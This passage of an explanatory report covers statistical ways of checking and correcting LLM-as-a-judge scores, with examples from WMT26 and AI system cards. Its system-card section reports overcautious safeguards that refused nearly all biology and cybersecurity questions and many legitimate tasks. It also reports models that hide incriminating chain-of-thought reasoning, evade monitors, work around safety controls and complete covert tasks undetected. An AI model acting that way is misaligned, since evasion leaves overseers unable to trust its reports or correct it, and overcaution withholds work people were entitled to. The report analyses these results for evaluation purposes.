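A team can use a labelled sample to estimate how many faulty segments would remain if reviewers checked, for example, the 30% with the worst scores. Garland and Berger stress that the sample must match the real work in language pair, subject and translation system. They suggest including at least about 50 good and 50 faulty segments. Their margins of error do not account for disagreement between human raters, so the true uncertainty is larger.

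### Detecting error-free translations at WMT26

In 2026 WMT added its first task that requires the judge to make this kind of decision. The judge labels each segment as error-free or not, rather than scoring it, so that a company could publish the error-free segments without human review. WMT26 (2026) counts a segment as error-free if its human score is at least 85 and the rater marked no errors in it. The judge may not use a reference translation, since a company translating new text wouldn't have one.

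The organisers expected one label to be much more common than the other, which makes accuracy misleading, so they chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. Let a be the number of segments the judge correctly calls error-free, b the number it wrongly calls error-free, c the number it wrongly rejects and d the number it correctly rejects. Then

MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

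The Matthews correlation coefficient is Pearson's r for labels coded as 0 and 1. Unlike Pearson's r for scores, it reaches 1 only if every label matches, so it measures absolute agreement. A judge that rejects everything, which WMT26 uses as a baseline, gets 0 by convention.

A company can't determine from a single coefficient whether publishing is safe. Suppose two judges label 1,000 segments, of which 200 are error-free.

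| | Cautious judge | Generous judge |
|---|---|---|
| Segments called error-free | 60 | 300 |
| Really error-free | 57 | 147 |
| Faulty | 3 | 153 |
| MCC | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The cautious judge would save little review work, but 95% of the segments it approves are error-free, while more than half of those the generous judge approves contain errors. WMT26 also planned to report precision (the share of approved segments that are error-free) and recall (the share of error-free segments that the judge approves), and a company should look at those first.

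Error-free segments are probably uncommon in the 2026 data. According to *In the Blind* (2026), raters marked 561,481 errors in 102,060 annotation items, an average of 5.5 per item. About half of the errors were minor, but even one minor error means a segment is not error-free. The average doesn't show how many items had no errors.

Participants had to choose their thresholds before seeing any of these ratings. WMT26 warned them not to apply the cut-off of 85 to scores from other sources without checking it, because the cut-off depends on how people rate. Contrastive ESA was also new, so the best threshold for the 2025 ratings might have been wrong in 2026. Garland and Berger therefore looked for a "robustness plateau", a range of thresholds over which the MCC hardly changes, instead of choosing the judge with the highest MCC on older data. In their example, the judge with the wider plateau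 has a slightly lower maximum MCC. That is a reasonable trade-off when the level of the human scores is likely to shift.

Another entry avoids a numerical threshold. The judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) lists errors and calls a segment error-free if the final list is empty. If it reports trivial errors more readily than human raters do, it will reject many segments that people would accept.

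### A release gate that ignored its judge

Agreement between a judge and people matters only if the judge's verdicts affect the decision. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model judged the agent in simulated conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add notes about suspected bugs. A separate automated gate then passed or failed each conversation.

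Human reviewers who read the same transcripts found nine recurring problems in one batch, and the automated process had captured two of them. In 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the gate failed none of the conversations.

The gate did not use the judge's scores, so these results are not evidence that the judge was poor. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote bug notes about 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming the order, and the judge had filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because it had no suitable category. None of the notes made the gate fail a conversation, and a judge in perfect agreement with people would not have blocked any either.

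A gate that passes everything has a J of 0. Its measured defect rate is always zero, so no statistical correction can recover the true rate from it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge the missing categories and connecting its scores to the gate. Whether this would work depends on the judge's false alarm rate, which they did not measure but which may be high. Two annotators independently read 80 of the conversations and found defects in 15 and 9 of them, or 16 different conversations (20%) in total. The judge wrote bug notes about 57% of conversations. If the two samples are comparable, either most of the judge's notes were false alarms or both annotators missed many defects. The researchers argue that people miss defects, since seven of the annotators' eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. But in either case, a gate that failed more than half of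 all conversations would be hard to use.

The "one in five" in the title is a rough figure. It counts recurring problems rather than single errors, and two out of nine has a 95% interval of 6% to 55%. The simulated conversations also included an unusually large number of difficult, many-step orders. The judge had particular trouble with problems that can be seen only by comparing several turns, such as a customer mentioning a dairy allergy after putting a milky drink in the cart.

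### Automated graders in system cards

When AI companies release a new model, they publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Many of the results come from automated graders, and the cards mostly use these results to compare the model with its predecessors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "safe completion" rates, the share of responses that do not break the company's safety policies. The test conversations come from cases that earlier models handled badly, and the card warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Because the graders, policies and data change between system cards, it also warns against comparing scores across them and gives new scores for older models alongside Astra's.

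OpenAI is therefore using these graders to show that the new model is no worse than the old one, not that harm is below a fixed rate. This is the right way to use scores whose level has no clear meaning, but the comparison assumes that the graders make equal errors on both models. The section on safe completions gives no error rates for the graders against human labels. Without those rates, a reader can't tell whether a small improvement comes from the model or from the grader.

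The card also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor caught the same share of such behaviour in both models and raised few false alarms, the behaviour fell by about half. But according to the card, Astra is also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, and can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. If the monitor relied on that reasoning and caught only half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, the flags would halve even if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol. OpenAI notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade, and Astra also behaved better in other tests in the card, so the improvement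 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

A very high score on a test means the grader rarely counted safe responses as failures, but it doesn't show how many real failures the grader missed. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages or documents to hijack the model, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. A grader that wrongly counted one safe response in 100 as a failure could not report such a high rate.

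Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, also relies on comparisons. An automated audit found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic still released the model, so it did not strictly require a new model to do at least as well as every earlier one. The card also discusses the audit's possible blind spots.

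The same card reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. False alarms can hardly have inflated such a low figure by much, but missed cases could make it far too low. The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert tasks undetected. The figure is therefore better read as the rate of detected cases than as the rate of the behaviour.

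Safety frameworks set fixed limits mainly on what a model can do rather than on how often it does something. In a post about preparing Astra for release, OpenAI says a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI used automated benchmarks and expert assessments to decide that Astra had reached "Critical". A person can check whether an exploit works, so the decision depends less on whether a grader's scores are at the right level. The greater risk is that the tests fail to bring out an ability the model has.

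When a limit does refer to a score, the developer has to decide whether to trust the scale. In tests of its ability to run online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared to have reached its ceiling. Both are good reasons to doubt that the score has its intended meaning. They would apply equally to a score below the threshold, so a developer should decide before testing how to respond to an unreliable result.

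Companies also use classifiers to block single outputs, and users can see the harm false alarms do there. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, and says its classifiers will block some harmless requests as a result. The earlier Fable 5's safeguards had already affected much legitimate work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still block requests more often than Opus 5's.

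## Can a small set of human labels correct a judge's scores?

A team that needs correct score levels can sometimes keep its current judge. If people label a few hundred outputs that the judge has also scored, the team can measure the judge's errors and correct for them. Researchers call these labelled outputs a *calibration set*.

### Working backwards from the pass rate

The judge's pass rate is p = (1 − spec) + J·θ, where θ is the share of outputs that people would pass. Solving for θ gives

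θ = (p + spec − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. The lenient judge has a specificity of 0.40 and a J of 0.38, and passes 79% of system A's answers, so

θ = (0.79 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.38 = 0.19 / 0.38 = 0.50

The same calculation corrects the scores of B, C and D to 60, 70 and 80%, so only D now meets the 75% standard. It doesn't work for a judge whose J is 0, such as the release gate that passed every conversation, because it would divide by zero.

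The correction works only if the team uses the right error rates. Suppose again that A's confident style hides its bad answers, so that the judge's true specificity on A is 0.10 and A's pass rate is 94%. A team that still assumes 0.40 would calculate

θ = (0.94 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.38 = 0.89

People would pass only 50% of A's answers. The correction has removed less than 5 of the 44 points of overstatement, and it has made the comparison with D worse, since A's false lead has grown from 3.6 points to 9.5. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general size of this error:

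error = [θ·Δsens − (1 − θ)·Δspec] / J

Here Δsens and Δspec are the true error rates minus the assumed ones, and J takes its assumed value. For A, the error is 0.5 × 0.30 / 0.38, or 39 points.

Training or selecting against the judge causes the same problem. If system A generates four answers and outputs one that the lenient judge passes, when there is one, the judge passes 99.8% of the outputs and people would pass 62%. Correcting the 99.8% with the old error rates would give 105%. The team would notice that this figure is impossible, but could miss the error in a plausible figure like 89%.

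When harms are rare, even a tiny mismatch between the assumed and actual false alarm rates is serious. Suppose 0.2% of a model's outputs are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.9% of the harmless ones. If the team assumes a false alarm rate of 1%, the corrected harm rate is 0.09%, less than half the true rate.

### Measuring the error directly

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. The team takes the judge's average over many outputs and subtracts the judge's average error on the few that people have labelled:

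estimate = judge's average on many outputs − (judge's average − human average on the labelled outputs)

Suppose the judge passes 79% of 10,000 answers from system A. People label a random 200 of these answers and pass 100, while the judge passes 158 of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 29 points too high, and subtracting that error from 79% gives a corrected estimate of 50%. If A's style inflates the judge's pass rate to 94% on the full set and on the sample (188 of 200), the measured error rises to 44 points and the corrected estimate is still 50%.

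However bad a judge is, the true average equals the judge's average minus its average error. The team doesn't know the average error over all the outputs, but a random, human-labeled sample of them gives an unbiased estimate of it. Chance in the sampling can make the corrected average a few points too high or too low, but these errors average out over repeated samples.

This argument fails if the labelled answers are not a random sample of the outputs, for example if the team labelled only answers that users had complained about, or if the labels come from another system. The lenient judge overstates D by 10.4 points, and subtracting that from A's 79% gives 68.6%, which is wrong. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the right answer for A even with D's labels, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems. Lee and colleagues found the same in a simulation.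 They kept the judge's error rates constant and the true share of correct answers at 50%, but varied that share in the calibration set from 25 to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased and the PPI estimate did not.

Rogan–Gladen works only if the judge has the same error rates on the calibration set as on the new outputs, and a team can check this only by labelling some of the new outputs. PPI instead needs a random sample of the new outputs, which the team can draw itself.

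A refinement called PPI++ lets the team decide how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human average on the labelled outputs + λ·(judge's average on many outputs − judge's average on the labelled outputs)

Suppose people pass 52% of the labelled answers from system A. The judge passes 82% of those answers but 79% of all A's answers, so the labelled sample probably contains slightly too many good ones. Ordinary PPI (λ = 1) subtracts the full 3-point difference, which gives an estimate of 49%. Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge and leaves the estimate at 52%. For this judge and system, the most precise estimate uses a λ of about 0.57, which gives 52 − 0.57 × 3 = 50.3%.

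Fiedler also shows that if a team uses labels from another system and assumes equal error rates, the only λ that removes the bias is 1/J, which makes PPI++ the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction. With D's labels, A's estimate is 80 + (79 − 90.4)/0.38 = 50%.

### Precision and the number of labels

An unbiased estimate can still be too imprecise to use. The table shows the standard error of system A's estimated pass rate when people label 200 random answers and the judge scores so many answers that the sampling noise in its scores is negligible.

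| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.7 points |
| PPI | 3.4 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 3.1 points |

With Rogan–Gladen, the team would do better to ignore the judge and count the 200 human labels. The reason is the J in the denominator. If the judge scores n outputs, and the calibration set contains m₀ bad outputs and m₁ good ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

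[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ²·sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

A J of 0.38 multiplies the variance by about seven. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than human labels alone. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, J must be at least 0.71 in the most favourable case, when half the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of answers to instructions.

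Lee and colleagues also reduce the variance by choosing how many good and bad answers to include. For the lenient judge and system A, the best split is about 156 bad answers and 44 good ones, because the specificity is much more uncertain than the sensitivity. This split lowers the standard error to 5.9 points. But people have to label an answer to find out it is bad, so the method mainly helps a team that already has a stock of known bad answers.

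Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the order of the three corrected estimates in the table holds generally. For pass/fail verdicts from an imperfect judge with a positive J, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. For graded scores, a team can improve on that precision by estimating the average human score for each judge score, since the relationship may not be a straight line.

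A test of the methods used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, with values of J from 0.14 to 0.46, and a random 10% of the votes served as the calibration set. For some combinations of judge and model, the 90% intervals from the judges' raw verdicts never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. The corrected intervals reliably contained it, but their widths differed greatly: 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, whose widest intervals covered nearly every possible win rate.

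The comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human labels alone. The calibration sets contained only 41 to 49 votes, and counting those votes would give a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than any interval in the comparison. With a large sample and the best λ, PPI++ is at least as precise as counting the labels, but here the team would have to estimate λ from very few labels, and the judges were too weak to contribute much.

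Rogan–Gladen's main advantage over PPI is that a team can reuse the labels. With 200 labels from one system, the team could correct the scores of all four systems in the running example and of every later one. PPI would need 200 new labels for each system.

### Sharing a correction between systems

Fiedler tested whether reusing labels is safe. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used the benchmark's answer key instead of human labels, with a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used labels only from Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma 3 a new one.

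The test set was two thirds of the 717 biology questions, and Gemma 3's accuracy on it was 0.048 higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of that difference, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
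| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared correction | +0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) | +0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +0.142 (0.090 to 0.195) | +0.133 (0.082 to 0.185) |

Both judges put the wrong model first, and the shared correction made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. When two systems share a correction, specificity cancels out of the difference between their corrected scores, which equals the raw gap divided by J. If J is positive, a shared correction can therefore widen a gap but cannot reverse one that points the wrong way.

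The assumption of equal error rates was badly wrong here. Each judge rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1 to 3% of Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. With a J that low, even a Rogan–Gladen correction based on each model's own labels was useless, because its interval ran from a large deficit to a large lead.

PPI++ got the sign of the difference right but overestimated its size, and three of its four intervals lie wholly above the true value. Most of the error comes from how the questions were split, though Fiedler treats it as a weakness of the method when the judge is poor. The calibration questions happened to favour Gemma 3 much more than the test questions did, and the judges were too weak to reveal it. The published error rates imply that Gemma 3 answered 193 of the 239 calibration questions correctly and Qwen 163, a lead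 of 0.126. An estimate from the human labels alone would therefore also have been too high, though by slightly less.

A team can look for unequal error rates by comparing J for the two systems, as Fiedler recommends. This check clearly detected unequal error rates in biology, but in mathematics the 95% intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.003 there, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 0.089 with one judge and 0.057 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ gave differences between −0.009 and −0.004. The check also requires labels from both systems, which reduces the labeling saved by sharing a correction.

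The law questions show the opposite pattern, in which the raw scores were far too high but the difference between them was almost exactly right. Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when only 33% and 31% were correct. The two errors happened to be nearly equal, so they almost canceled out. PPI++ lowered the estimates to about 37% and 36%.

### How many labels a judge saves

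In PPI, the human labels remove the judge's bias, and the judge's scores serve only to make the estimate more precise. This changes what makes a judge good. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) work out the consequences for machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*

Suppose a team wants to know how much better people rate one translation system than another. For each text, let d be the difference between the two systems' human scores and f the difference between their metric scores. People rate L texts, and the metric scores many more. The PPI++ estimate is

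average d on the rated texts + λ·(average f on many texts − average f on the rated texts)

Let r be the correlation between d and f across texts. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − r²)·var(d) / L

Without the metric, the variance of the estimate would be var(d)/L. The metric therefore reduces the number of ratings the team needs for the same precision by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.4 saves 16% of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.71 saves half. Gao and colleagues average r² over all pairs of systems and call the result the *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio*. In resampling experiments on six WMT datasets, it predicted which metrics saved the most ratings, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99.

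Because the formula squares r, a metric that correlates negatively with human ratings can save as many ratings as one with an equally strong positive correlation. The rated texts show the sign of the correlation, and λ becomes negative to compensate. This benefit is mostly theoretical. On English-to-German translations from WMT22, the metric REUSE ranked the systems largely in reverse, but its correlation on single texts was so weak that it would have saved less than 1% of the ratings.

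A bias towards one system doesn't matter either. Adding 20 points to all of one system's metric scores could make the metric rank the systems wrongly, but it would change every f by the same amount and leave r unchanged. Conversely, a judge that passes each system's answers at random, at the same rate as people would, ranks the systems perfectly but doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

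The WMT23 results for English-to-Chinese translation show how much the two qualities can differ. Spearman's rho here compares the metrics' ranking of the 15 systems with the human ranking.

| Metric | Spearman's rho for systems | Human ratings saved |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.95 | 18.6% |
| BERTScore | 0.59 | 11.3% |
| prismSrc | 0.17 | 7.4% |
| MetricX-23 | 0.91 | 6.1% |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 0.3% |

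PrismSrc is the worst metric in the table for ranking systems, but it reduces the number of human ratings needed by more than MetricX-23, which ranks systems very well. Of the two, MetricX-23 is the better choice for a team without human ratings, and prismSrc is the better choice for a team that plans to collect some. CometKiwi is better than both of them for either purpose.

The type of item-level agreement that matters also depends on the question. A metric must detect differences between translations of the same text to help compare two systems, but it can also help estimate one system's average score by predicting which texts are difficult. Even sentinel-src, which doesn't use the translation, could reduce the number of human ratings needed to estimate a single average. It wouldn't reduce the number needed for a comparison, because it gives both systems the same score.

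These savings are modest. On four of the six datasets, the best metric's ratio was between 0.09 and 0.19. In the WMT22 data, having people rate both systems on the same texts made a larger difference. Rating them on different texts more than doubled the variance of a comparison based on human ratings alone. The usual significance test is unreliable with very few ratings. In simulations with 20 rated texts and no true difference, it gave a significant result up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test that Gao and colleagues developed stayed close to 5%.

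### A limit on the savings

PPI seems most useful for evaluating a new system that may be better than the judge, since raw verdicts are least trustworthy there. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how badly those verdicts can fail. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks a system correct whenever their answers match. Two systems both get those 80 right, but one gets 5 of the other 20 right and the better one gets 15. The judge scores the first system at 95 and the better one at 85, the reverse of their true scores, because it marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right on the 20 questions it misses.

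Human labels can remove this bias. However, Dorner and colleagues prove that if scores are pass/fail and the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge scores.

Suppose the system and the judge each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. At best, their mistakes fall on different questions, so the judge catches all 10 of the system's wrong answers but also rejects 10 correct ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.44, which means 44% fewer human labels are needed. If both were more accurate, the largest possible reduction would approach but not exceed 50%. If some of their mistakes fell on the same questions, the reduction would be smaller.

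In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, using a judge rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, and did so only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. The limit on this reduction depends on whether the judge is more accurate than the system it scores, and both judges and systems have improved greatly since then.

Even so, halving the number of labels can be worthwhile. Jain and colleagues spent an estimated 200 hours labeling programming feedback, so halving the labels would save about 100 hours of work.

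A team may also be able to avoid the limit, which doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the system it scores. Marking an answer is often easier than producing it, especially with a reference answer or a program that can run the code. A judge with such help may therefore be more accurate than the system even if it could not have answered the questions itself.

Another way around the limit is to use more information than a pass/fail verdict. Dorner and colleagues prove only a slightly weaker version of their result for judges that give continuous scores. Chen and colleagues suggest predicting the human label from both the judge's verdict and features of each item, which would help if, for example, the judge errs mostly on long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach. It builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows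 them to differ between groups of outputs.

A team can also reuse labels from other systems. The limit applies only to labels for the system under evaluation, so a shared Rogan–Gladen correction could need no new labels. But that correction is unbiased only if the judge's error rates are equal across systems, and they differed in Fiedler's biology test.

A judge that is more accurate than the system it grades may still save few labels. The lenient judge agrees with people on 69% of A's answers and 86% of D's, so its verdicts are right more often than either system's answers are good. The limit therefore applies to neither system, yet with PPI++ the judge saves only 22% of the labels for A and 27% for D. With 200 labels, D's estimated pass rate of 80% would have a standard error of 2.4 points, against 2.8 from the labels alone, so most of the precision comes from the human labels. The estimate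 would be about two standard errors above the 75% standard.
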